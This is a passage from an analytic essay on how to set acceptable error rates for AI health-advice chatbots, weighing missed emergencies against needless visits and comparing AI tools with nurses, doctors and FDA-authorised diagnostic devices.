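| 50 | 2.0% | 554 | 701 | −980 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 752 | 750.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.50% | 851 | 775 | 505 |
| 500 | 0.20% | 910 | 790 | 802 |
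| 2,000 | 0.05% | 940 | 798 | 951 |

Sending nobody is best when H is below about 6, System B when it is between about 6 and 99, System A when it is between 99 and 1,584, and sending everybody when it is higher. People who disagree about H can therefore still agree on a system. For example, someone who puts it at 150 and someone who puts it at 1,000 would both choose System A.

This matters because nobody can measure H directly. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit to a formula by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The formula assigns a profit to each correct alarm and a loss to each false one, and the paper comments that both are unknown in most applications. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) list as an advantage that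 the method does not require outside data on costs and preferences. An analyst can draw the curve without those data, but someone still has to decide which part of it to read.

Both systems in the example give fixed advice. A model that estimates probabilities could instead move along the curve, recommending urgent care more readily as H rises. Systems A and B might be the same model with different instructions, in which case the maker would be choosing a cutoff rather than a product. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) showed that the right cutoff depends on whether the aim is to limit harm to health, limit financial costs or gain information.

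### The highest acceptable miss rate

A limit also needs a comparator, meaning whatever people would otherwise rely on, such as a telephone nurse or a web search. If the model's loss must not exceed the comparator's, then

highest acceptable miss rate = (comparator's loss − model's needless visits) / (H × emergencies)

Suppose the comparator's loss is 30,000 and H is 100. A model with 80% specificity causes 19,800 needless visits, which leaves 10,200 for missed emergencies. Each missed emergency adds 100, so the model may miss 102 of the 1,000 emergencies, a limit of 10.2%. At 90% specificity, needless visits fall to 9,900 and the limit rises to 20.1%. Below about 70% specificity, needless visits alone exceed 30,000, so no miss rate is low enough.

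The comparator's loss has to use the same H as the model's. Suppose the comparator's loss of 30,000 comes from 150 missed emergencies and 15,000 needless visits. If H doubles to 200, that loss rises to 45,000. The limit on the miss rate then rises from 10.2% to 12.6% for a model with 80% specificity, and falls from 20.1% to 17.6% for a model with 90% specificity. As H increases further, both limits approach the comparator's own miss rate of 15%, because needless visits make up a smaller share of the loss.

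Under this formula, a company that cuts needless visits in half is allowed to miss nearly twice as many emergencies. If H is right, patients as a whole are no worse off, but many people would reject this trade for at least some errors, such as telling someone with the classic signs of a heart attack to go to bed.

A limit of zero missed emergencies is hard to defend in general. It amounts to making H infinite, which lowers the threshold to zero, so the only policy that satisfies it is to send everybody to hospital. Zero is a more sensible target for errors with no offsetting benefit. For example, recommending a lethal dose of a common painkiller does not spare other users a trip to hospital. For missed emergencies, a regulator could combine the formula with a fixed ceiling. A ceiling of 10% would rule out the model with 90% specificity, because it misses one emergency in five, despite its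 low rate of needless visits.

The severity of the missed emergencies also matters. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 emergencies are immediately life-threatening and have an H of 550, and that the other 900 have an H of 50, so the average is still 100. If 40 of System A's 50 misses are life-threatening, its loss rises from 24,800 to 42,300. If none of System B's 200 misses are life-threatening, its loss falls from 24,950 to 14,950. The two systems were nearly tied, but System B now has a much lower loss, even though neither system's sensitivity has changed.

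Studies of real triage tools suggest that this distinction matters. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%. In the study with the highest rate, researchers individually reviewed 21 critical assessments and found no case in which the tool had compromised safety. In another, the tool under-triaged 11% of cases, none with life-threatening symptoms. The lowest rate may be low partly because that study counted only harmful under-triage. Separate limits for each level of severity would make such figures easier to compare, and the strictest limit could apply to the few emergencies in which an hour's delay can kill.

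An overall miss rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. If 100 of the 1,000 emergencies happen to people writing in a second language, and 30 of System A's 50 misses are among them, the system misses 30% of their emergencies and 2.2% of everyone else's. Its overall rate is still 5%, below the limit of 10.2%. Applying the limit to each group separately would expose the problem, but it would require many more test cases. A company could meet a rule that required only equal rates by making its product worse for the majority, but doing so would not help it meet a maximum for each group.

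### Who sets the harm ratio

Developers currently make most of these decisions, usually without stating a number. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, a Swedish survey, notes in its introduction that developers largely set performance targets and that it is often unclear how much they consider users' preferences. Their choices still imply a harm ratio. A company that could release either system and picks System A is acting as if H were above 99.

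Older symptom checkers, which ask a fixed series of questions, leaned towards caution. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, they over-triaged in 34.2% of evaluations and under-triaged in 9.2%, or about 3.7 over-triage errors for each under-triage error. The ratio for laypeople given the same task was 1.5. These ratios also depend on the mix of cases, so they are not values of H. For example, System A makes 396 needless referrals for each emergency it misses, but it is the better choice at any H from 99 to 1,584.

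Users have a claim to set H themselves because they bear most of the consequences. *The threshold model revisited* criticises the original model for leaving out the decision-maker's own values, which differ between people for good reasons. For example, an uninsured person may have to pay the equivalent of a month's rent for a visit that would only take up an insured person's evening. A chatbot could ask about such circumstances and adjust its advice. But a needless visit also lengthens the wait for everyone else in the emergency department, and users have little reason to take that into account. A health service does have reason to, but it might set H too low to protect its budget.

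*Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* reports that physicians, who see the effects of false alarms at work, worried that AI systems tend to favor sensitivity over specificity and so produce more false positives.

### What physicians and the public say they would accept

The Swedish survey, *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026), asked directly about acceptable error rates. Questionnaires were mailed in 2025 to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 adults, and about 225 physicians (45%) and 155 members of the public (31%) responded. The three tasks were triaging chest pain, triaging a sore throat, and detecting a heart attack on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For each task, respondents read how well humans perform, then gave the largest number of cases that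 an AI could miss or refer needlessly and still be acceptable.

| Chest pain | Emergencies referred, out of 100 | Needless referrals, out of 100 non-emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse, as described in the questionnaire | 84 | 66 |
| Physicians' minimum for AI | 95 | 50 |
| Public's minimum for AI | 100 | 50 |

Both groups also required the AI to outperform humans on the other two tasks. With a sensitivity of 95% and 20 needless referrals per 100, System A would barely meet the physicians' standard for chest pain. System B would not meet it, and neither system would meet the public's standard.

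A harm ratio cannot be worked out from these answers, because respondents set the two limits separately. Applying the limits literally can mean choosing the worse system. In the running example, a system that only just met the physicians' standard would miss 50 emergencies and send 49,500 people to urgent care needlessly. At H = 100, its loss would be 54,500, more than twice that of System B, which fails the physicians' standard. Preferring this system to System B makes sense only if H is above 297. The standard is easier to justify where emergencies are more common. If one caller in ten had an emergency, H would only have to be above 27.

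The public's demand for 100% sensitivity, taken literally, implies an infinite H. Arvidsson points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI can easily avoid missing any serious disease by declaring everyone sick. The same respondents wanted fewer needless referrals than the nurse makes, so they evidently would not accept unlimited false alarms. Many may have written zero to mean "as few as possible". The form of the question can also limit the answer. *Radiologists’ Expectations of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer Imaging* offered respondents five levels of sensitivity, from 80% to 99%, so nobody could choose 100%.

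A better survey would describe System A and System B, give the number of missed emergencies and needless visits for each, and ask people to choose. Repeating the question with different numbers would show the point where they switch, which is their harm ratio. The Swedish sample would also need to be larger and include more people who have used AI for health advice, since only about one in ten people in the general sample had. The University of Gothenburg acknowledges that the response rate leaves some doubt about how well the results represent the population.

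Participants in British research set a lower standard. The research company Ipsos held workshops with 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff in March and April 2026. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports that participants generally expected AI tools to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time in a real-world setting. AI would not have to outperform the clinician to meet this standard, but matching a clinician who has enough time is still demanding. Participants could also discuss the question, unlike people filling in a form at home.

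Other surveys ask whether people think AI makes more errors, not how many they would accept. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 36% gave answers favourable to AI when asked whether it would make more or fewer errors than doctors, 29% gave unfavourable ones and 35% were ambivalent. Even so, half distrusted a computer to make medical decisions, and 23% trusted it. Patients with macular disease, which damages central vision, seemed to care more about results. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, they ranked different ways of deciding on further treatment, and the error rate and the presence of a second check mattered most. It mattered little whether a human or an AI made the decision, and hardly at all which of them checked it.

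The evidence that people tolerate fewer errors from AI than from humans is therefore mixed. The Swedish survey supports this claim most directly, but it lacked a comparison group that was asked how many errors they would accept from a new nurse. People might demand better than current performance from any replacement, human or AI.

A stricter standard for AI also has a drawback. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes that even modest accuracy can be valuable if it eases workloads or expands access to care. If people would otherwise use the comparator with a loss of 30,000, rejecting System B because its sensitivity is below 95% would add 5,050 to the loss for every 100,000 conversations, equivalent to about 50 missed emergencies at H = 100. One argument for strictness is that a single fault in a popular model can affect millions of people before anyone notices. That is a reason to monitor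 the model closely and allow a margin for uncertainty, but errors already in the total should not be counted twice because a machine made them.

People's willingness to accept AI advice also depends on what they would gain. *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a survey of 8,000 members of the British public by the Health Foundation, a health charity. In the survey, 70% said having a human check an AI tool's outputs mattered more than getting test results as quickly as possible. But 45% said getting health advice quickly mattered more than always getting it from a person. Someone with a worrying symptom at midnight faces a choice closer to the second one.

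Average answers hide disagreement here too. In the same survey, 49% of people in England said they would be happy to use AI-generated advice for non-urgent care through the National Health Service's app. Among casual workers and people who depend on state benefits, 35% said they would be and 36% said they would not. In the macular study, people with more education tolerated more risk. Basing H on the average answer, or on the views of whoever replies to questionnaires, could therefore expose poorer and less educated users to more risk than they would choose.

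A regulator or health service is better placed than a company to settle such differences, because it can consult the people affected and be held accountable for the result. It could publish a range for H, say 50 to 200, and require companies to report their loss at both ends. In the running example, System B would have the lower loss at H = 50 (14,950 against 22,300) and System A at H = 200 (29,800 against 44,950), so the regulator would have to narrow the range to choose between them.

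## Choosing what the model is compared with

The formula for the highest acceptable miss rate includes the comparator's loss, so the choice of comparator can determine whether a model passes. Almost any product looks acceptable when compared with no advice, even though almost none would match the best specialist in the country. The fairest comparator depends on what the person asking would have done without the model.

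### What people would otherwise rely on

Few people with a new symptom can ask a specialist. A specialist's judgement makes a good reference standard, meaning the answer that graders treat as correct, but many family doctors, like many chatbots, would fail if they were required to perform as well as a specialist. A family doctor or other generalist is closer to what people with access to care would use. However, a generalist can examine the patient and read the records, and is seldom available at night.

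A telephone triage nurse does nearly the same job as a chatbot answering a question about a symptom. Both have to judge urgency from a conversation, without seeing the person, and researchers have studied how often nurses get it wrong. But many places have no nurse line, and nurses' error rates on urgency are of little use for judging a model's answers about lab results or drug interactions.

A web search is a realistic alternative for almost everyone. It may also be harder to beat than it sounds, because *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found people no better off with chatbots than with searches or their own judgement. People who get no advice decide for themselves and some of them go to hospital, so "no advice" seldom means that everybody stays at home.

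In the running example, whether System A does more good than harm depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that people left to their own judgement miss 300 of the 1,000 emergencies and make 9,900 needless visits. If H, the harm ratio, is 100, their loss is 39,900. Suppose also that a doctor seen the next day would miss 100 emergencies and send 9,900 people to urgent care needlessly, for a loss of 19,900. System A's loss is 24,800. For every 100,000 conversations, it therefore reduces the loss by 15,100 if the users had nobody to ask, and increases it by 4,900 if they would otherwise have seen the doctor. System A does more good than harm if fewer than about three-quarters of its users give up a doctor's visit because of it.

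That total would not help someone who cancelled an appointment on System A's advice, so the two groups need different comparators. A chatbot cannot easily tell which group a user belongs to, but it can ask, and it can avoid much of the harm by never advising anyone to cancel an appointment they already have. The doctor's figures should also include the effects of waiting, because a doctor who correctly recognises a stroke the next morning has often done so too late.

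### Severe errors in NOHARM, and the harm of doing nothing

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a large test of AI medical advice, includes doing nothing as a comparator. Its 100 cases cover ten specialties and come from real electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist, who replies from the patient's record without seeing the patient. The researchers changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. They also made 1,000 variants of the cases by changing details that specialists judged irrelevant to the right advice.

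Eight AI models proposed good and bad things a doctor might do in each case, and the researchers condensed these into 4,249 management options, such as ordering a blood test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the advice should include the option, so leaving it out is an error of omission. Recommending an option rated 3 or less is an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe under the World Health Organization's definition, which covers shortened life, major lasting harm and the need for life-saving treatment.

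The main analysis covered 20 recent models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Even the worst system did better than doing nothing, but its rate of potential severe harm was still about two-thirds as high. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Every model scored lower on the variants, even though these should have made no difference.

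More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Some of these reflect how the models wrote and how software graded their answers. Asking general-purpose models for complete answers improved their scores, and the grading software often counted a step as missing if an answer implied it without stating it. A doctor could probably infer an implied step but a patient often could not, so the strict grading is arguably more appropriate for advice to the public than for the doctors' questions in the test.

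NOHARM does not measure how often chatbots harm the public. Doctors wrote the questions and knew which facts to include, and most of the cases were puzzling but not urgent. No patient followed the advice, so the harm is only potential, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading the rates as real clinical events. The 37% for inaction would probably be lower among ordinary users, because a doctor had already thought these problems worth sending to a specialist. The raters ignored costs and pressure on health services, so the test leaves out much of the burden of needless referrals.

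### Physicians with and without AI

Wu and colleagues then ran a randomised crossover study with 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each physician wrote plans for six NOHARM cases: two with conventional resources such as web searches but no AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Because every physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between physicians largely cancel out.

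The score combined how much of the appropriate care a plan included with how much of what it recommended was appropriate. Mild, moderate and severe errors had weights of 1, 8 and 24. These weights work rather like a harm ratio, but the researchers chose them because they kept the ranking of models stable, not because anyone had judged one severe error to be as bad as 24 mild ones.

Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below the leading models working alone. Those who used the GPT-5.4 chat sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all its suggestions to their own, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it, so the physicians had evidently thought of useful steps that it missed.

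This result is good evidence that AI can help doctors write more complete plans, but weaker evidence that models give safer advice than doctors. The main measure was the combined score, which favors thorough written plans, not the rate of severe errors. A doctor may leave out routine counselling because it can wait for the next visit. AI models had also proposed the options, so a sensible step that only a doctor would think of might earn no credit.

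The study also makes it harder to choose a comparator, because "a doctor" may now mean a doctor using a chatbot. A doctor with a chatbot can perform better than a doctor alone, but does not reliably remove the model's errors. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined clinicians using an AI system in African primary care. Evaluators found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the system's responses (7.8%), including 37 (2.5%) that raised major safety concerns. In 67 of the 115 cases, the clinician appeared to have followed the harmful advice at least in part.

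### How often doctors and nurses make mistakes

Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014) give a widely cited estimate for American outpatient care in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*. They combined three studies based on medical records. One covered primary care visits followed by an unexpected return or hospital admission, and the other two covered the diagnosis of colorectal and lung cancer. They defined an error as a missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence available at the time. The combined rate was 5.08%, or about 12 million adults a year, and they estimated that about half of these errors could be harmful. Record reviews miss errors that leave no trace in the records, such as when a patient recovers anyway or goes to a different hospital.

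*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker et al., 2023) starts from diseases instead of visits, and estimates that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables about 795,000 Americans a year. The researchers multiplied the number of people who develop each of several dangerous diseases by published estimates of how often doctors miss the disease and how often a miss causes serious harm, then extrapolated to other diseases. On average, doctors missed 11.1% of cases, but the rate ranged from 1.5% for heart attacks to 17.5% for strokes and 62% for spinal abscesses.

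The total is disputed. An error in any of the multiplied figures carries through to the result, and the paper gives a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. Emergency physicians' organisations had already objected to a related 2022 review with the same lead author, partly because its estimate of deaths relied on a single death in a Canadian study of about 500 patients. Reviews of hospital deaths also produce much lower figures. In *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (2020), Rodwin and colleagues estimated about 22,000 preventable deaths a year from errors of all kinds, whereas Newman-Toker and colleagues attribute 371,000 deaths to misdiagnosis alone. Deaths outside hospital and diagnoses that nobody ever made account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The miss rates for individual diseases are more useful than the total for setting a limit on a chatbot,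 because a test can measure the chatbot's miss rates too.

The measured error rate of telephone triage depends heavily on the method. *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (Huibers and colleagues, 2011), a systematic review, found that triage was safe for 97% of all callers and 89% of callers with urgent problems. In studies that used simulated patients with high-risk problems, it was safe only 46% of the time. The same kind of service had an error rate of 3%, 11% or 54%. A company would make its chatbot look far too good if it tested the chatbot on ordinary conversations and compared the result with the 54%, and far too bad if it tested the chatbot on difficult emergencies and compared the result with the 3%.

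### Does AI make twice as many errors as doctors?

Mixing methods in this way makes it easy to claim that AI errs "twice as often as doctors". Penn State's inaccuracy rate of 23.8% is about twice the 11.1% miss rate for dangerous diseases and nearly five times the 5.08% rate for outpatient care. But the 23.8% is a share of answers to prompts from a competition, the 11.1% is a share of people with dangerous diseases, and the 5.08% is an estimate for the adult population, so neither ratio is meaningful. A fair comparison gives the model and the clinicians the same cases and has the same people mark both sets of answers without knowing which came from the model.

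Microsoft came closer to this in a study published in *Science* in October and announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians both worked through simulated cases taken from the New England Journal of Medicine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. Each case begins with a few sentences about the patient, and the doctor or AI system then asks questions and orders tests. An AI model with access to the full case file reveals findings only on request, and makes up plausible results for tests not in the file. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one. The researchers also estimate the cost of the tests, which discourages ordering every test.

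On these very hard cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that physicians without references scored 22% on the hard cases, so access to books and web searches alone raised physicians' score by 14 percentage points. It also reports the objection that specialists or teams would handle such cases in a real hospital. The hard cases all have a disease to find, so they don't measure how often the system would diagnose one in a healthy person. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients.

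*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared nurses with ChatGPT 4o and xAI's Grok 3 on 1,505 real patients at a children's emergency department in Istanbul. Each assigned the children to five levels of urgency, and the study judged these ratings against those of paediatric specialists. Nurses recognised 48 of the 129 critical cases (37.2%), ChatGPT 4o recognised 107 (82.9%) and Grok 3 recognised 126 (97.7%). But Grok 3 rated 36.3% of all the children as more urgent than the specialists did, compared with 12.4% for nurses and 9.1% for ChatGPT 4o. Only 37.2% of the children Grok 3 rated critical were critical.

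Most of the nurses' errors were by only one level, and they were wrong by two or more levels for just 1.8% of the children. The models received age, symptoms, chronic illnesses and vital signs that staff had already collected, which a parent at home could not supply as reliably. The study also left out injured children and those who came by ambulance. The study treated the specialists' ratings as correct, so it cannot show whether a model would have done better than the specialists.

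Clinicians' decisions are a worse standard for judging an AI when the clinicians have seen its answer first. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. Because the clinicians could see the list, this figure measures agreement with the AI and is weak evidence of its accuracy.

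The best support for the "twice as often" claim comes from a comparison of hospital notes. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026), Zhu, Pan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp write ward round records for 256 patients with acute poisoning. Three senior physicians marked these and the original records without knowing who had written them. The models' records contained 1.7 and 1.9 times as many errors on average as the physicians' records, and more than twice as many omissions. Few records in any group had errors that could cause permanent harm or worse: two by physicians, five by GPT-5.1 and eight by DeepSeek. DeepSeek still received the highest overall quality score, so counting errors and judging overall quality can rank the same records differently.

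| Comparison | What counted as an error | Clinicians | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI, very hard cases | Wrong diagnosis | 64%, with references | 17% |
| Microsoft AI, emergency cases | Wrong diagnosis | 53% | 20% |
| Aygun and colleagues, all children | Wrong level of urgency | 46.9% (nurses) | ChatGPT 4o 23.9%, Grok 3 53.0% |
| Aygun and colleagues, critical cases | Critical case missed | 62.8% (nurses) | ChatGPT 4o 17.1%, Grok 3 2.3% |
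| Zhu and colleagues, ward round records | Errors per record | 1.38 | GPT-5.1 2.31, DeepSeek 2.56 |

Older comparisons also disagree. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies, mostly of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Clinicians were more accurate in 20 of them and models in 10, but two-thirds of the studies had a high risk of bias. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, physicians rated ChatGPT's answers to health questions as more often correct and less often harmful than an expert panel's answers.

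"Twice as often" is wrong as a general statement. It roughly fits the errors that two models from late 2025 made in hospital notes, but in Microsoft's tests the doctors made more than twice as many errors as the AI. Neither result shows how a current chatbot compares with a nurse or doctor when a member of the public describes a symptom in their own words.

### Whether AI should meet a stricter standard

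Even with a fair comparator, some people argue that a model should have to do better than a human. One reason is that its errors are correlated. If two doctors each miss 5% of emergencies and their errors are independent, a patient with an emergency who sees both has a 0.25% chance of being missed by both. If a model also misses 5%, someone who asks it twice may get the same wrong answer both times, which would leave the miss rate close to 5%.

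NOHARM offers some support for this argument. Combining models from different companies improved the advice more than having a model review its own work, which suggests that different models make partly different errors. Doctors' errors are not independent either, because some cases are hard for everyone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who had not seen an AI system's wrong suggestion still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%). Those who had seen it did so in 29 of 51 (56.9%), though the difference was not statistically significant. A second human opinion therefore helps less than the 0.25% suggests, and so does a doctor's check on a chatbot.

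Scale is another reason for caution, because one fault in a popular model can reach millions of people. This justifies a safety margin large enough to keep the model's loss below the comparator's even at the pessimistic end of the test's uncertainty range.

A chatbot also cannot examine anyone, though neither can a telephone nurse. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on a study in *Science* in which the AI worked from text alone, while doctors in practice also rely on images, sounds and nonverbal cues. This is a good reason to test a model on what patients type instead of on a clinician's summary. If the test does that, the error rate already includes mistakes caused by the lack of an examination, and a stricter limit would count them twice.

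Unclear liability is harder to dismiss. A patient whose doctor was negligent has someone to sue and a professional body to complain to, but it is less clear who would compensate a person harmed by a general-purpose chatbot. An uncompensated injury is worse for the patient, which could justify a somewhat higher harm ratio. Still, settling who pays is the more direct remedy, because a lower error rate would leave the remaining victims without compensation.

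The main argument against a strict standard is that withholding help can also cause harm. Wu and colleagues raise this when they ask "compared with what?" and point to the 37% of cases in which inaction could have caused severe harm. In the running example, requiring a model to match the next-day doctor would rule out both systems, which would mostly harm people with the least access to care. For people with no doctor to ask, losing System A would add 15,100 to the loss for every 100,000 conversations, equivalent to 151 more missed emergencies.

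That argument is strong for people who have no alternative, but companies also sell chatbots to people who do. A health service might also close its nurse line because a chatbot is available, and the chatbot would then need to beat only the poorer care that remained. A regulator could avoid lowering the standard in this way by fixing the comparator in advance. For questions about symptoms, the most defensible choice is a good telephone triage nurse, because the nurse does the same job with similar information. Where no nurse line exists, a model that falls short of that standard could still be worth allowing if it clearly improves on people's own judgement and does not discourage them from seeing a doctor when they can.

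## Error rates that regulators have accepted in home tests and diagnostic software

The FDA has authorised one product that misses nearly six in ten of the cases it looks for, and another that raises a false alarm for four in five harmless skin lesions. Both decisions were defensible and are worth studying before setting a limit for chatbots, because the agency had to weigh missed illness against needless referrals and consider what people would do without the product. The table lists five precedents, the first four in order of sensitivity. Glucose meters come last because they give a measurement instead of a yes or no.

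| Product | Use | Required | Achieved | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's hypertension notification (2025) | Warns Apple Watch owners aged 22 or over who have no diagnosis of high blood pressure | Sensitivity 30%, specificity 90% | Sensitivity 41.2%, specificity 92.3% | 2,229 people enrolled, 1,863 analysed |
| IDx-DR (2018) | Checks adults with diabetes for eye disease in a doctor's office | Sensitivity 85%, specificity 82.5% | Sensitivity 87.4%, specificity 89.5% | 900 people enrolled, 819 analysed |
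| OraQuick (2012) | Lets people test themselves for HIV | Benefits that outweigh the risks of false results | Sensitivity 91.7%, specificity 99.98% | 4,999 people |
| DermaSensor (2024) | Helps physicians who are not dermatologists assess suspicious skin lesions in patients aged 40 or over | Higher sensitivity than primary care physicians, and sensitivity plus specificity above 100% | Sensitivity 95.5%, specificity 20.7% | 1,005 people with 1,579 lesions |
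| Home glucose meters (2020 guidance) | Let people with diabetes measure their own blood sugar | 95% of readings within 15% of the laboratory value, 99% within 20% | Each maker must show this for its own meter | At least 350 untrained users per meter |

### Products that miss many cases

Apple's feature analyses 30 days of data from the watch's optical pulse sensor and notifies the wearer if it finds a pattern that suggests high blood pressure. People in the trial wore the watch for a month and measured their blood pressure at home for comparison. The FDA (2025) cleared the feature for sale over the counter after it exceeded performance goals set in advance. According to the *Review Summary* (2026) from PMDA, Japan's medical device regulator, the goal for sensitivity was only 30%, so a feature that missed two-thirds of cases could have met it.

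Such a low goal makes sense only if users don't take the absence of a notification to mean that their blood pressure is normal. About 30% of the people in PMDA's analysis had high blood pressure. Among those who wore the watch long enough and got no notification, 22% (331 of 1,516) had it. Apple's declared purpose for the feature therefore includes a warning that the absence of a notification does not indicate the absence of hypertension. Some wearers will feel reassured anyway, and PMDA made its approval conditional on Apple taking steps to ensure that users understand the product.

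A notification is right about 71% of the time, and a wrong one usually leads to no more than some blood pressure readings or a visit to the doctor. High blood pressure generally does its damage over years, so there is time to find a missed case later. Cardiovascular Business' *New Apple Watch Ultra 3 makes early hypertension detection a priority* reports an expert's view that the usual alternative, a single check at a yearly appointment, is not very sensitive either. However, false alarms build up with use. In a two-year study with six separate 30-day periods, specificity was 86.4%.

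IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It gives the doctor an explicit negative result, which is more reassuring than no result, and it had to meet a much higher standard. To test it, staff at ten primary care clinics took photographs after four hours of training, and a specialist centre graded better images of the same eyes. The system missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease.

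Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, explains why the agency accepted these misses. The disease progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch it, and patients should still see an eye specialist every year. A false positive leads only to an eye examination that the patient should have had anyway. Most of the misses were also less serious cases. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the system found 37 of the 38 people whose sight was under threat, including all 16 with the most advanced form of the disease.

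The yearly examination is a limited safeguard. Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* quotes an FDA official as saying that about half of people with diabetes do not see their eye doctor every year. Those people have the most to gain from a test at their family doctor's office, but they are also the least likely to have a specialist correct a false negative. Approving the device still seems right, because many of them would otherwise have had no eye test at all. Specialists also miss cases, and Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists' sensitivity ranged from 33% to 73% against the same grading standard.

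The 85% requirement was also less strict than it looks, because the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The measured sensitivity was 87.4%, but with only 198 cases the true figure could have been as low as 81%. Anyone who applies the 85% figure to a chatbot needs to say whether it refers to the measured rate or to the lowest rate consistent with the test results.

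The FDA has no fixed minimum accuracy for such software. It cleared Apple's feature as "substantially equivalent" to Viz HCM, which clinicians in hospitals and clinics use to check ECGs for a different disease, one of the heart muscle. Viz HCM has a sensitivity of 68.4%, 27 percentage points higher than Apple's, and a specificity of 99.1%. Even at that specificity, roughly 86% of its alerts would be false, because only about two people in 1,000 have the disease.

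### A product that raises many false alarms

DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light into a skin lesion and recommends either monitoring it or investigating further. Innolitics' *DermaSensor*, another copy of an FDA decision summary, describes a trial in which primary care physicians judged each lesion themselves, scanned it without seeing the result, and then took a biopsy. The device flagged 214 of 224 high-risk lesions (the three common skin cancers and highly atypical moles) and 1,074 of 1,355 harmless ones, which gives it a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7%. The physicians' sensitivity was 83.0% and their specificity was 54.2%.

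One of the trial's two main requirements was that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%. Meeting this requirement shows only that the device does better than chance. On the Youden index, the device scores 0.16 and the physicians 0.37, so a regulator choosing by this index would have preferred the physicians working alone. The FDA accepted the low specificity because a missed cancer, particularly a melanoma, is much more dangerous than a needless referral. It also relied on the physician to weigh the result against everything else known about the patient.

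In the trial, following the device instead of the physicians would have found about 28 more high-risk lesions and sent about 454 more harmless ones to a dermatologist, or about 16 needless referrals for each extra high-risk lesion found. The device is therefore the better choice for anyone who considers a missed skin cancer worse than 16 needless referrals. In a separate study, physicians who saw the device's result alongside a picture of the lesion raised their sensitivity from 82.0% to 91.4%, while their specificity fell from 44.2% to 32.4%. With the same mix of lesions as in the trial, that would mean about eight needless referrals for each extra high-risk lesion found, roughly half as many as when the device's result is followed without the physician's judgement.

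A chatbot that talks directly to the public has no physician to do this, so DermaSensor's specificity of 20.7% is a poor precedent for it. The device's 95.5% sensitivity mostly reflects less dangerous cancers, which made up most of the high-risk lesions and which it almost always flagged. It caught only 24 of the 29 melanomas (82.8%). Its negative results were also hard to reproduce, with only 46% agreement when physicians scanned the same lesion twice.

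A product with so many false alarms may not stay on the market even if regulators authorise it. Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* describes an earlier skin cancer device with a specificity of 10%, which left the market because it led to unnecessary biopsies and had limited clinical use.

### Tests that people read for themselves

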